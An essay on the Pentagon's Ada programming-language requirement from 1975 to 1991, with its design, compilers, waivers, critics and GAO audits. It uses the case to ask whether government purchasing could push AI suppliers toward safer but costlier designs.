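# The Pentagon's Ada programming language requirement and what it shows about buying safer AI

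## How a government can use its purchases to change a product

Ada is a programming language that the US Department of Defense commissioned in the 1970s, mainly for the computers inside weapons and command systems. The department wanted software that failed less often and cost less to maintain, so it made Ada a condition of its contracts. In 1975 it set up a working group to settle on a common language. In 1983 a memo from Richard DeLauer, an under secretary of defense, required Ada for all new mission-critical applications. Directives in 1987 widened the rule to most of the software the department bought or wrote, according to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), an expert review of the policy. In 1990 Congress passed a statute requiring Ada for all software development where the language was cost-effective, according to *Programming Language* (1991) from GAO, the agency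 that audits federal programs for Congress. The department dropped the requirement in 1997.

A similar question now arises with artificial intelligence: could a government get suppliers to adopt safer designs, even if they make AI systems more expensive or less capable, by refusing to buy anything else? The extra cost or lost capability of a safer design, compared with the best unsafe alternative, is usually called a safety tax. For example, an AI model that has to write out its reasoning in plain words, so that people can check it, carries a safety tax if it answers more slowly than a model without that requirement.

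### Buying and regulating

A regulator's rule covers everyone who sells a product. If a transport ministry requires airbags, no carmaker can legally sell cars without them in that country. A taxi company can also insist on airbags, but its rule affects only carmakers that want to sell to taxi companies. A government can act as a regulator or as a buyer, and as a buyer it is like a much larger taxi company.

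The US government now sets many of its rules on military AI through contracts. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this "regulation by contract" and points out that contracts, unlike statutes, bind only the parties that sign them. One AI developer's promise to the Pentagon does not bind its competitors.

Under the Buy Clean initiative, which began in 2021, federal agencies favored steel, concrete, asphalt and flat glass made with lower carbon emissions. *Green Public Procurement Was Supposed to Reduce Emissions. It's Also Reducing Competition* (Chiaradia, 2026) contrasts this approach with a carbon tax, which raises costs for all firms and leaves each one to decide how to respond. Under a purchasing standard, only firms that meet the standard can sell to the government. Firms that don't meet it lose the government as a customer but keep their other customers.

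A supplier that faces such a condition can refuse, comply, or build a separate version. If it refuses, it risks losing the government's business. The AI company Anthropic took that risk in early 2026, when it would not drop its limits on military uses of its models and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, although in that case the buyer wanted fewer restrictions on the product. If the supplier complies, it changes the product that every customer gets. If it builds a separate version for the government, it can leave the ordinary product alone. A steelmaker, for instance, could run one low-emission furnace for public contracts and keep its other furnaces as they were. Federal purchasing rules allow for this. Under the *FAR Overhaul* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, an item can still count as a commercial product after its maker has made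 minor changes to meet government requirements.

If suppliers refuse to meet the government's requirement, nobody gets the safer product. If they build a separate version for the government, only the government gets it. Even when suppliers comply, the requirement may change less than it seems to. If the only bidders are firms whose products already met the standard, the government has found better suppliers but has not changed how anyone makes their products.

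A company's size also affects the choice, because proving that a product meets a standard takes paperwork and expertise. Chiaradia notes that these costs are not proportionally lower for a small firm. A national cement producer can spread them over dozens of projects, while a family-owned concrete plant may have only a handful of local contracts. Buy Clean therefore paid for some of the paperwork. In the first year, 153 companies, including two major steel producers, filed their first declarations of the emissions behind their products.

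A buyer's influence also depends heavily on its share of a supplier's revenue or of the whole market. For example, public buyers account for roughly half of concrete purchases and a quarter of steel purchases in the United States. The two measures can differ. A shipyard that builds only destroyers depends entirely on one customer, while a software company might sell to the same navy and earn nearly all its money elsewhere. A buyer's share can also change over time. Allen recalls in *Procurement Rules Aren't the Sustainability Answer* that the federal government was once the dominant buyer of computer hardware and used that position to set rules for technology companies.

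Supporters of purchasing as a policy tool expect it to affect much more than the government's own orders. According to an article in The American Prospect, if officials set standards above those of ordinary commercial products, rather than accepting whatever industry already offers, their orders can pay for an innovation before a consumer market for it exists. The wider public can buy the result later.

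Purchasing rules are also practical because an administration can often change them without a new statute and can defend them as ordinary good management of public money. But the next administration can undo them just as easily. President Trump, for example, rescinded the order behind Buy Clean on his first day back in office.

### What a buyer can ask for

A buyer who wants a better product can set a performance requirement or a design requirement. A performance requirement states what the product must achieve and how the buyer will check it, but leaves the method to the supplier. A design requirement tells the supplier how to build the product. The Defense Standardization Program, the Pentagon office for specifications, gives an engine as an example. A performance specification can require the engine to run on a particular fuel, because the engine has to work with the existing fuel supply,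 but it cannot require certain materials, because that would dictate the design.

The Ada requirement was a design requirement. It specified the language in which contractors had to write a program but set no limit on how often the program could fail.

Reliability is hard to check, so a buyer who wants it may specify how the software is made instead. Suppose the department wants flight software that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, and suppose failures occur at random at a steady rate. To be 95 percent confident from testing alone, testers would need about 30,000 hours without a failure, which is more than three years on one machine. Ease of maintenance is even harder to measure at delivery, since the people who will have to change the code may not start work for another decade. An inspector can see at once which language a program uses, but a buyer who requires a particular language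 has to choose a suitable one, and it has to remain suitable for as long as the rule lasts.

Design requirements usually allow exceptions because no method suits every project. Under the Ada requirement, a team could ask for a waiver, which was official permission to use another language. For example, a team redesigning an old program written in Fortran, an earlier language, could request one by arguing that staying with Fortran would cost less over the program's life.

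A different kind of exception covered commercial off-the-shelf software, meaning ready-made products that companies sell to the general market. An army office might buy the same word processor as a law firm, for example. Under the federal definition, the seller must offer the product to the government without modification. The department required neither Ada nor a waiver for such software, according to the National Research Council. A customer who buys a finished product accepts design decisions already made for other customers.

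Federal agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). An agency buying this way would have to ask for something other than the standard product before it could ask for a safer design.

### Who decides in a US defense purchase

A rule such as the Ada requirement passes through several groups of people, so the Pentagon does not act as a single customer. The people who write the rule are not the ones who have to follow it.

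The official closest to the product is the program manager, a military officer or civilian who runs the development of one system, such as a missile or a radar. The department had about 729 program managers when GAO surveyed them for *Best Practices* (2005). A program manager typically reported to a program executive officer, who oversaw a group of related systems. The program executive officer worked under the service acquisition executive, the senior buying official of the Army, Navy or Air Force.

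The Office of the Secretary of Defense, the department's central civilian staff, oversees all of the services. It issues rules that apply to every service, as the Ada directives did. It can also hold up individual programs. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, describes three milestones at which an official decides whether a program may go on to its next phase. That official was an under secretary of defense for some programs and someone within the service for others.

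These officials write little code. The prime contractor, which holds the main contract, does most of the development and hires subcontractors for the rest. It employs the programmers, owns or rents their tools, and knows far more than the government about what changing languages would involve. Congress appropriates the money each year and can turn a department's policy into law.

The need for an Ada waiver arose among the contractor's programmers and in the program manager's office. A much more senior official, either the service acquisition executive or an assistant secretary of defense, decided whether to grant it. These senior offices considered the request separately from other big decisions about the program, such as whether the program was ready to move to the next phase.

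In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace the program executive officers, and that each program manager would report directly to one of them. The Air Force has since named these executives for all 17 of its portfolios.

### Savings that arrive after the manager has left

The case for a requirement like Ada rests largely on life-cycle cost. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.101 Definitions* (2026) defines this as everything the government pays to acquire, operate, support and dispose of an item. For a fighter aircraft's software, it includes the original programming and decades of corrections and upgrades. According to the Congressional Research Service, up to 70 percent of a weapon system's life-cycle cost can come after the military starts using it.

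In a hypothetical case, a program manager can have software written in a familiar language in four years for $100 million, after which maintenance will cost $10 million a year for 20 years. A safer language would take six months longer and cost $115 million, but would cut maintenance to $7 million a year. The total would be $300 million with the familiar language and $255 million with the safer one. Even discounted at 5 percent a year, the $3 million annual savings are worth about $37 million on the day maintenance begins, well above the extra $15 million for development, so the department should prefer the safer language.

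Before full development begins, the program manager signs a baseline that sets the program's goals for cost, schedule and performance, and superiors measure the program against it. If that baseline assumes the familiar language, using the safer one counts as a 15 percent cost overrun and a six-month delay. The comparison leaves out the savings, which come years later in someone else's maintenance budget.

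The program manager will almost certainly have left before the maintenance savings begin. GAO found in 2005 that program managers generally stayed no longer than three or four years, whereas Toyota, Siemens and Motorola, which it studied for comparison, kept theirs until the product was finished. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) reports that major weapon programs now take more than 12 years to deliver a first usable capability. If managers still left after three or four years, three or four of them would hold the job before the savings began.

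A manager could give an honest estimate by writing the higher cost into the baseline from the start, but this could put the program's funding at risk because programs compete for money. GAO concluded in 2005 that success in practice meant attracting money for a new program and then keeping it. A manager who asks for $115 million when a rival asks for $100 million has to explain the difference to people who may also have left before the savings arrive.

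A contractor may have little reason to push for code that other companies can easily maintain. If only the original developer can maintain a system, the department has to keep paying that company for the work. With code that is easier to take over, the company could lose that income to a competitor. A contractor with a fixed price and a close deadline also has reason to use the language its programmers already know.

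One way to deal with this is for the Office of the Secretary of Defense to require the choice that looks expensive to each manager but cheap to the department as a whole. The office still has to rely on those managers to apply the rule, and on other officials to judge their requests for exceptions. The National Research Council thought the Ada policy gave programs an incentive to choose what was not best for the department, because it separated the choice of language from a program's other engineering decisions.

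The 2025 reform moves some of these decisions closer to the individual program. The new portfolio executives may trade cost, schedule and performance against each other. Lopez (2026) reports in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* that they are to prioritize fielding systems quickly and achieving results in military operations. A safer design would be hard to justify on speed if it took longer to deliver and made up for the delay only in later maintenance.

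## 1968 to 1983: why the Pentagon commissioned its own language and what made it safer

### Rising costs and hundreds of languages

The direct cost of the Defense Department's computer systems rose 51 percent between 1968 and 1973, according to David Fisher's *A Common Programming Language for the Department of Defense* (1976). Fisher wrote the study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon. Hardware was getting much cheaper in those years, so officials blamed software. By 1973, the department was spending an estimated $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year on it.

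The 51 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It combines hardware and software, and covers only systems the department reported under a 1965 law on government computers. Computers inside weapons generally fell outside that law's main reporting category, so the figure may miss many of the systems that worried officials most. Consumer prices also rose by more than a quarter over the same period. The National Research Council later noted that some people argued the department was simply paying for computers that did more.

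About 56 percent of the software money went to embedded systems, which are computers built into larger machines such as aircraft or missiles. Business data processing took 19 percent and scientific work about 5 percent. Embedded programs often had 50,000 or 100,000 lines or more and stayed in use for 10 to 15 years. Programmers changed them constantly, and a year's revisions could be as large as the original program.

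Programmers usually write readable statements in a high-order language, and a program called a compiler translates them into instructions for a particular computer. Nearly all the department's business programmers used one such language, COBOL, and its scientists used another, Fortran. Embedded systems had no common language. Many programmers working on them still wrote out the machine's instructions one by one in assembly language, while others used a language a contractor had invented for a single project. Fisher put the number of general-purpose languages and dialects in the department at 450 or more, but did not know whether the true figure was 500 or 1,500. According to the National Research Council, nobody ever made a thorough count.

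Each language needed its own compiler, training courses and tools for finding errors. Because every project started from nothing, the tools stayed primitive. A contractor who invented a language at public expense was often the only company that used it, which made it hard for the department to give maintenance work to anyone else. Fisher called such a language "a handy device to assure a continued flow of business to the contractor."

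An individual project still had little to gain from being the first to switch to a shared language. No existing language for embedded systems came with good, widely shared tools, so the project would probably have to pay for a new compiler anyway. Designing a new language as well cost only a little more, and that language would suit the job better.

Officials hoped for large savings. By a common rule of thumb, a programmer produced ten working instructions a day. The RAND Corporation calculated that raising this to eleven would in theory save the Air Force $100 million a year. In an experiment for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a team at MIT used well-developed tools to write a program that recognized hand-sent Morse code. By the count Fisher thought fairest, the team produced 491 instructions per working day. But this was a single project by experts who had built the tools themselves,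 and the count included data tables as well as program code.

Fisher wrote that a common language would not by itself make the department's software cheaper or more reliable, though it could remove obstacles to both. He also thought a full comparison of costs and benefits was impossible, because software costs were scattered across weapons contracts and rarely identifiable. The department therefore went ahead without a reliable estimate of what it would save.

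The Pentagon had a foreign example to follow. In 1970 the British Ministry of Defence adopted the language CORAL 66 for real-time systems, which must respond within strict time limits. The ministry required every computer used in a weapon system to have a tested and approved CORAL 66 compiler. According to Fisher, the language then spread widely in British commercial industry.

### From Strawman to Ada

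By 1974 the Army, Navy and Air Force were each looking for a common programming language for their own use. In January 1975 the Pentagon's director of research and engineering asked them to work together, and they formed the High Order Language Working Group. Colonel William Whitaker of the Air Force chaired it, and Fisher was its technical adviser.

The group released its first draft of requirements for the language, called Strawman, in April 1975. Wheeler's *Steelman On-Line* quotes the language designer Arthur Evans, who thought the requirements contradictory and far too ambitious. Evans later learned that the group had written them that way on purpose, because experts who would have ignored a sensible draft were happy to explain what was wrong with a bad one. More than 200 people from defense offices, contractors and universities contributed to later drafts.

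The next version was Woodenman, followed by Tinman in January 1976. Of Tinman's 98 requirements, 78 described the language itself, and the rest concerned compilers, tools and management.

Six contractors then compared 23 existing languages with Tinman. *Report to the High Order Language Working Group (HOLWG)* (Amoroso, Wegner and colleagues, 1977) summarized the results. No language came close enough to adopt, but almost all the evaluators thought a new one was feasible. The report recommended starting from Pascal, PL/I or ALGOL 68. It also warned that designers could easily put every requested feature into one language "by brute force," but would find it much harder to keep that language simple and reliable.

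Meanwhile, in November 1976, the department restricted its projects to a temporary list of seven approved languages, according to *Ada Joint Program Office Objectives and Progress* (Kramer and McDonald, 1984). Two months later the evaluators judged five of the seven, including COBOL and Fortran, unsuitable even as starting points for the new language.

The Department of Defense (1977) issued the next version, Ironman, in January 1977. Several of its requirements concerned reliability:

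- The language had to "avoid error prone features" and "maximize automatic detection of programming errors."
- It had to be "strongly typed," meaning that a compiler could work out what kind of data each variable held before the program ran.
- It had to have "no implicit conversions between types."
- It was to "emphasize program readability over writability," since more people would read a long-lived program than would write it.

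Ironman used "shall" for firm requirements and "should" for goals that had no objective test. It used "should" for the goal of helping people write reliable programs and "shall" for the rules on strong typing and conversions.

DARPA ran an international competition to design the language. It received seventeen proposals and paid four companies to develop preliminary designs, known as Green, Red, Blue and Yellow. In April 1978 it narrowed the field to Red, from the American company Intermetrics, and Green, from a team led by Jean Ichbiah at the French company CII Honeywell Bull. The final requirements, called Steelman, followed in June. Green won in 1979, and the Defense Department named it Ada after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician.

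Ada became a military standard in December 1980, and the department set up the Ada Joint Program Office to manage it. The designers kept revising the language as compiler writers and early users raised questions. The American National Standards Institute polled 96 reviewers on a revised version, and only four were dissatisfied. The institute approved the standard, known as Ada 83, in February 1983, and the program office then froze the language for about five years.

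### How Ada catches mistakes

Ada's designers wanted the compiler to find as many coding errors as possible before a program ran. Errors the compiler missed were supposed to cause a visible failure at run time rather than a wrong answer that nobody noticed.

Much of this depends on types. In many languages, a length in feet and a length in meters are both just numbers, and a programmer can add them by accident. In Ada, a programmer can declare `Feet` and `Meters` as separate types. If someone adds a `Feet` value to a `Meters` value, the compiler reports an error and produces no program. To combine them, the programmer has to write an explicit conversion.

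A type can also have a range. A programmer might declare that a compass heading is a whole number from 0 to 359. If a calculation produces 412, a check stops the program from storing it as a heading. The programmer also declares which index numbers are valid for an array, which is a numbered list of values, and the program checks each index before using it.

Suppose an aircraft has four fuel tanks, and a sensor sends a tank number along with a reading in liters. In Ada, part of the program might look like this:

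```ada
type Tank   is range 1 .. 4;
type Liters is range 0 .. 900;
Level : array (Tank) of Liters;

procedure Store (N : Integer; Reading : Liters) is
begin
   Level (Tank (N)) := Reading;
exception
   when Constraint_Error => Report_Fault;
end Store;
```

A similar program in C, a language that was already spreading in commercial software, might look like this:

```c
int level[4];

void store(int n, int reading) {
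    level[n - 1] = reading;
}
```

Now suppose the sensor develops a fault and sends tank number 5. Both programs compile, because the sensor's value isn't known until they run. When the Ada program runs, `Tank (N)` fails to convert 5 into a tank number because 5 is outside the range. The program raises an exception, which is a signal that something has gone wrong. It then skips the assignment and runs `Report_Fault`, so the stored fuel levels don't change.

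The C program calculates an index of 4. C numbers this array from 0 to 3, so index 4 is just past the end. The C language does not define what happens when a program writes there. Typically the program writes the reading over whatever is next in memory, which might be the aircraft's altitude, and keeps running. The mistake may show up only much later, in a part of the program that has nothing to do with fuel.

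The Ada compiler also rejects the program if the programmer forgets the conversion and writes `Level (N)`, because `N` is an ordinary integer and not a tank number. In C, both values are integers, so the compiler accepts a call to `store` even if the programmer swaps the tank number and the reading. A C programmer can add a line that checks whether `n` is between 1 and 4, but has to remember to do so every time.

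Ada's checks require the programmer to write more, and they slow the finished program because it has to compare numbers as it runs. Fisher had argued that faster code would partly make up for the extra writing, because the compiler would have more information to work with. For example, if a variable of type `Tank` already holds a valid tank number, the compiler can often leave out a second check. Programmers can also turn the checks off to gain speed, but they then lose the protection at run time.

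An exception is only useful if the programmer has planned a sensible response to it. If nothing in the program handles the exception, the part where it occurred stops. Stopping is better than corrupting the altitude in some systems, but it could be just as bad in a flight control computer that has to keep running.

Ada's packages help with programs that are too large for one person to understand. A package has a specification, which lists what other programmers may use, and a body, which contains the code that implements it. A radar package might offer a function that returns the distance to a target and hide the calculation in its body. Another team can rewrite the calculation ten years later without changing the rest of the program, provided the specification stays the same. The compiler checks every use of the package against its specification, even when one company wrote the package and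 another wrote the code that uses it.

Embedded systems often have to do several things at once, such as reading sensors while updating a display. Ada lets programmers write each activity as a separate task. When two tasks need to exchange data, one can wait until the other is ready, so that neither reads a half-updated value. In most languages, programmers had to rely on an operating system for this, and their code then depended on that system. Ada's built-in tasks let them move a program to another computer more easily. However, tasks made Ada harder to implement, and programmers could still make mistakes if they let two tasks change the same variable directly.

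In 1997, the National Research Council judged Ada to be ahead of C and C++ in this kind of checking. The council was comparing the languages' features, and measurements of how many defects Ada programs contained came later.

### Testing whether a compiler was really Ada

The department could not rely on a rule requiring Ada if each compiler company decided what Ada was. Earlier military languages had split into dialects, according to Kramer and McDonald, because nobody made compiler writers follow the definition. Some writers left features out and others added their own. A program written for one company's compiler might then fail on another's, and the department would again depend on the original supplier.

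The program office allowed no subsets or supersets of Ada, so a compiler had to accept the whole language and nothing more. The government registered "Ada" as a trademark, and the office arranged for compilers to go through a set of tests called the Ada Compiler Validation Capability.

The tests were small programs. Some were correct, and the compiler had to translate them into programs that gave the right results. Others contained deliberate errors, and the compiler had to reject them. One might try to store a number of liters in a variable meant for a tank number. A compiler that accepted this would fail, even if it handled every correct program properly, because Ada's safety depends on the compiler rejecting such errors.

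Before signing a contract, a department official could check whether a compiler had passed validation without needing to understand compilers. But the tests covered only a sample of possible programs, so a compiler could pass and still contain errors. The tests also did not measure how quickly a compiler worked or how fast the programs it produced ran. On some early projects, contractors bought validated compilers and found them too slow for the job.

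### Hoare's objection

Ada's best-known critic was Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who had been advising the project since 1975. In October 1980 he received the Turing Award, one of the highest honors in computing. In his award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) argued that the language had become too complicated to trust. He asked his audience not to allow Ada in its current state to be used for nuclear power stations, cruise missiles or early warning systems.

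Hoare supported much of what Ada was meant to do. In the 1960s he had helped write a compiler that made programs check every array index. When his company offered customers a way to switch off the checks for speed, they all refused, because they knew how often index errors happened. He was horrified that language designers in 1980 had still not learned this lesson.

Hoare objected to the number of features in Ada. A programmer who does not fully understand a language can't be sure what a program will do, and each new feature can interact with all the others. The compiler is also a large program, and a mistake in it can turn correct code into a faulty program. In the 1960s Hoare had worked on a standard for PL/I, a language designed to suit every kind of user, and had judged that nobody could write a wholly reliable compiler for something so complex.

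He believed the Ada project had started with the right goals, including reliability and simplicity, but had gradually given them up for more power. He singled out exception handling as dangerous. He did not explain why in the lecture, but one likely reason is that an exception can make a program jump from almost any statement to a handler elsewhere, which makes the code harder to follow.

Hoare thought the designers could still rescue Ada by cutting it down, but the rules prohibited subsets. "If you want a language with no subsets, you must make it small," he said.

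His evidence came from other languages. Nobody had yet built a large system in Ada, so neither he nor its supporters could show whether its complexity caused failures. He put the burden of proof on the supporters, which seems reasonable for a language meant for missiles.

People were still debating the lecture in 2002. In an online discussion that year, McKennot (2002) claimed, without giving evidence, that it had led many academics to abandon Ada. Eachus (2002) replied that Hoare had been right about the 1980 version but that most of his criticisms did not apply to Ada 83. Rogers (2002) pointed out that Hoare later wrote the foreword to an Ada textbook.

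Others responded more practically, by taking Hoare's advice and making Ada smaller. Amey (2002), of the software company Praxis, wrote in the same discussion that the lecture had influenced the decision to create SPARK, a restricted form of Ada for critical software. Another set of restrictions, the Ravenscar profile of 1997, limits how programs can use tasks, so that engineers can work out in advance whether each task will finish on time.

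These restricted versions did not bring back the dialects that the program office feared. The office's rule applied to compilers, and teams could still use only part of the language. A program that avoids exceptions and complicated tasks is still an Ada program, and any full Ada compiler should accept it. A project could therefore use a simpler language without becoming tied to one supplier.

This answered Hoare's worry about programmers better than his worry about compilers. A team could ignore half of Ada, but any company building an Ada compiler had to implement all of it. Wheeler, who supports Ada, calls the rule against subsets a terrible mistake for this reason. He thinks an official smaller version, perhaps without tasks, would have been far more practical on the computers of the early 1980s.

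## 1983 to 1991: from a Pentagon memo to an act of Congress

### The memo of June 1983

In early 1983 the Defense Department had a standard language but no rule requiring anyone to use it. A rival plan for cutting software costs, the pending instruction 5000.5X, would have made the services buy computers built to government-owned designs, so that they would need fewer programming languages. The Navy liked this approach because its new machines could run its old programs.

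GAO's *DOD Should Change Its Approach To Reducing Computer Software Proliferation* (1983) recommended against the plan. GAO wanted the department to standardize the language and leave the design of computers to industry. It said the services should state what a computer had to do and let companies compete to supply it, and should use Ada for new software or justify using something else. In effect, GAO recommended a performance requirement for hardware and a design requirement for software.

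GAO cited predictions that a single language would save the department $24 billion over 16 years. It found no widespread use of Ada in the department, so nobody could check the predictions against experience. GAO advised the Ada Joint Program Office to help the services practice with the language before they had to build working systems in it.

The department moved faster than that. On 10 June 1983, two weeks after GAO published its advice, Richard DeLauer sent the services the memo that began the Ada requirement. It covered mission-critical software, which broadly meant software for weapons, intelligence, and command and control. Programs entering advanced development, when contractors build and test prototypes, had to use Ada from January 1984. Programs entering full-scale engineering development, when contractors complete the design, had to use it from July 1984.

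DeLauer circulated the memo with a draft directive, the Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1983), which set out the details. Contractors could use only validated compilers. Systems already formally committed to another approved language could keep it. Nobody needed permission to buy off-the-shelf software that the department did not expect to modify, and business programmers could keep using COBOL. In other cases, a service could grant a waiver for a particular system.

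DeLauer told the services to follow the draft at once, before it was issued as official policy. The department never issued it. The formal instruction on programming languages from 1976, which predated Ada, remained in force until April 1987, so the requirement rested on a memo and a draft for almost four years.

Some programmers doubted the requirement from the start. Davis (1983), in *Ada in six months*, guessed that officials had made the announcement to see how people would react, and thought the 1984 dates were unlikely to be met. The Army and the Air Force did issue procedures in January 1984 that required Ada in major programs. The Navy did not, mainly because it had no way to run Ada on most of the computers in its ships and aircraft.

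### A rule that came before its tools

The first "production-quality" Ada compiler passed validation in June 1983, the same month as the memo (Rowley, *Ada Compiler Status and Assoc'd DoD Policy*, 1983). It came from Rolm and worked with Rolm and Data General computers. A missile's guidance computer needed a different compiler. Someone had to write it, get it through validation, and make the programs it produced small and fast enough for the missile.

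This took years. The department's list had only 14 validated compilers in early 1986, according to the *Ada Adoption Handbook* (Hefley, Foreman and colleagues, 1992), a guide for program managers from the Software Engineering Institute, a research center that the department funds. By then both of DeLauer's deadlines had passed. The National Research Council later described the early production compilers as "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive" and said they delayed contractors' move to Ada and discouraged some of the first users.

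Part of the problem was that C compilers were much easier to write than Ada compilers, and companies expected to sell more of them. When a new processor came out, a C compiler was typically available first, and an Ada compiler was often last.

The Navy's problem was worse because it used custom-built computers that weren't sold commercially, so private companies had little reason to write Ada compilers for them. In March 1983 the Navy signed a $354 million production contract for one such computer, the AN/UYK-44. GAO had warned in 1981 that the computer's design was poorly suited to Ada, and a software company that studied the design for the Navy also found problems.

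Ada compilers for the AN/UYK-44 and a related machine, the AN/UYK-43, were still going through validation in November 1988. Until then, the Navy did not require managers who used its standard computers to request waivers, GAO found in a review published in March 1989. So for nearly five years, the requirement had little effect on software for the computers the Navy relied on most at sea and in the air. In 1985, however, the Navy began requiring Ada, or a waiver, for programs that ran on commercially available computers.

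Each service also paid for tools of its own:

- The Army began the Ada Language System in 1980 and intended it for a new family of standard battlefield computers. It canceled those computers in 1984 and ended the tool project in 1986, after spending about $32.6 million. The project had produced more than 70 tools, which the Army released to the public.
- The Navy took the Army's tools as its starting point and adapted them to its own computers. GAO put the expected cost at about $79.7 million. The department replied that the Navy had spent $46.5 million so far and would have spent $64.8 million by the main delivery in September 1990. The rest was for later improvements.
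- The Air Force started in 1979 with plans for a compiler and a full set of tools that worked together. After costs grew and the schedule slipped, it cut the project back to the compiler alone and finished that in 1987 for about $11.8 million.

The three projects cost about $124 million. The Navy needed its compilers because nobody else would write them. The other two projects look harder to justify in hindsight, since companies were soon selling compilers for most ordinary computers. But the Army released early versions of its tools in 1983 partly to get industry interested, and this may have helped.

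The number of validated compilers rose to 78 by May 1987 and 501 by October 1992. The Ada Board, a committee of compiler writers, language designers and government staff that advised the program office, credited the department's early actions with pushing industry to develop Ada tools. This is plausible, because a company is more likely to write a compiler if the Pentagon has announced that its contractors will need one. But the first contractors to obey the rule bore much of the burden, because they had to work with the worst compilers. Their experience gave Ada a poor reputation that, according to Hefley and colleagues, it still had in 1992.

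### From weapons to payroll

In 1987 the department put the requirement into formal directives. William Taft, the deputy secretary of defense, signed two of them within four days.

Directive 3405.2, the Department of Defense's *Use of Ada in Weapon Systems*, came first, on 30 March 1987. It made Ada the single common language for computers that were part of weapon systems, "effective immediately." It also covered computers used to train crews, run diagnostic tests, or simulate or research weapons. A new weapon had to use Ada throughout its life. An existing weapon had to use it for any major upgrade, defined as redesigning or adding more than a third of the software. If a radar had 90,000 lines of code, a team could rewrite 20,000 of them in the old language but not 40,000.

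The directive allowed a few exceptions. A weapon already in full-scale development could keep its language until its next major upgrade. Ada was preferred but not required for some hardware test equipment and for off-the-shelf software that the department would not modify. Each service had to name a senior official to monitor its use of Ada, and had 150 days to send the Pentagon a plan for adopting it.

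Directive 3405.1, the Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987), followed on 2 April and was much broader. It covered all of the department's software and applied even to "nonappropriated fund activities," such as the shops and clubs on military bases. Finance staff in the Comptroller's Office had prepared it, according to *Second DoD Directive* (1987), a notice to Ada users.

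The directive made Ada the single language for weapons, intelligence, and command and control. For every other application, including payroll, accounting and logistics, managers also had to use Ada unless another approved language would cost less over the software's life. The list of ten approved languages included COBOL, Fortran and Pascal, but not C. The directive also gave preference to off-the-shelf packages where an analysis of life-cycle costs supported them.

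The original case for Ada did not fit payroll software very well, because business programmers already had a common language in COBOL. The department expanded the requirement because it expected other software to benefit too. Business programs also last for decades, and a shared language could let the department train programmers once and move them between projects. But business programmers would have to give up COBOL and the tools built for their work.

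In the late 1980s, Ada was difficult to use with databases. A payroll program spends much of its time looking up and changing records, and most database systems let programs do this through a query language called SQL. Ada programs had no standard way to use SQL. Engineers proposed at least four methods, and each had technical problems. One group designed a version of SQL that programmers could write within Ada, but Ada already used the SQL keyword "select" for something else. Programmers had to type "selec" instead, and existing SQL tools did not work with the new version.

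The services also read Directive 3405.1 differently. The Army and the Air Force required Ada for both weapons and information systems. GAO reported in 1991 that the Navy required it only for weapons and let managers of information systems choose Ada or any other approved language. The directive made Ada the default for information systems too, and allowed other languages only when they were cheaper over the software's life.

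### What GAO found in 1989

In June 1987 the chairman of the House appropriations subcommittee on defense asked GAO to look into the policy. He supported its aims but worried that the department was relying more and more on an "as yet unproven" language.

GAO had trouble even finding out who was using Ada. The department and the services identified 123 projects in October 1987. The Air Force later sent records of 34 more, and GAO staff found another 41 while visiting five sites. The program office kept a list, but reporting was voluntary and managers had little reason to do it. GAO gave up on a full count and studied 100 projects.

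Of these, 79 were in development, 8 were still being planned and 13 were complete. The completed projects were mostly studies and software tools. The few finished applications included two training systems, a simulator and a manufacturing system, but no weapons. A weapons program that started in 1984 could easily take longer than four years, so this doesn't show that Ada had failed in weapons. But the department had widened the requirement to all of its software before it had much experience of Ada in the systems it was designed for.

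More than half of the 100 projects used another language alongside Ada, and 44 used assembly language. The department called these figures misleading because projects in other high-order languages also used assembly language for the parts that had to run fastest, and GAO had not compared those projects with the Ada ones.

GAO could not work out what Ada had cost. The projects it studied included 77 that were developing software for operational systems, at a total estimated cost of more than $74 billion. None of the 77 recorded the cost of its Ada programming separately. The department's policy required managers to calculate the cost of using Ada only when they wanted to use another language, so managers who followed the rule produced no evidence on whether it saved money.

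GAO did find two figures for what the department had spent on supporting Ada:

| Spending | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Ada Joint Program Office | $60 million |
| A joint program on software technology, known as STARS | $94 million |
| Software Engineering Institute | $48 million |
| **Three support organizations, 1982 to 1988** | **$201 million** |
| 5 studies | $1 million |
| 11 demonstrations | $49 million |
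| 7 software tool projects | $139 million |
| **23 studies, demonstrations and tool projects** | **$190 million** |

The two totals can't simply be added. The department pointed out that the program office and STARS had paid for some of the 23 projects, so GAO might have counted the same money twice. It also said that only about 10 percent of the institute's budget went to Ada. Counting only that share would reduce the first total to about $158 million. GAO kept the full amount because the institute worked mainly in Ada and the department expected savings from better software methods as well as from the language.

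GAO could not find any project designed to measure Ada's long-term savings. Neither the director of the program office nor the officials responsible for Ada in the three services knew of one. The closest was an Air Force project that tested whether missile programs could share about 450 pieces of Ada code. In December 1987, the under secretary of the Army had told an Ada conference that he had yet to see convincing evidence that the language reduced costs.

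The program office's director expected the evidence to appear as more projects finished. The department was less hopeful in its written reply, suggesting that such evidence might never appear because its use of software was growing so fast. Growth can indeed raise total spending even when each program becomes cheaper, but that is a reason to compare similar projects in different languages, which the department had not set out to do.

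### Five technical problems

GAO also listed five technical issues. The first was the shortage of compilers and other tools, which had mostly eased by 1988 except on the Navy's computers. The second was compiler quality, since managers had no complete set of tests for comparing compilers' performance.

The third issue, timing, was the most serious for weapons. Some real-time systems have to respond within a few milliseconds. For example, the Army was developing a system to jam enemy weapons from helicopters, and its computers had to react in less than four milliseconds. Ada's built-in tasks were meant for this kind of work, but programs could take too long to switch between them, and programmers could not reliably make them run in order of priority or on a fixed schedule. The Software Engineering Institute advised managers to have small, critical parts written in assembly language instead.

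The fourth issue concerned systems in which several connected computers share the work, such as a ship's fire control system. No high-order language had features designed for this, and Ada's tasks would be useful only once engineers had dealt with the timing problems. The fifth was that Ada had no standard connection to SQL.

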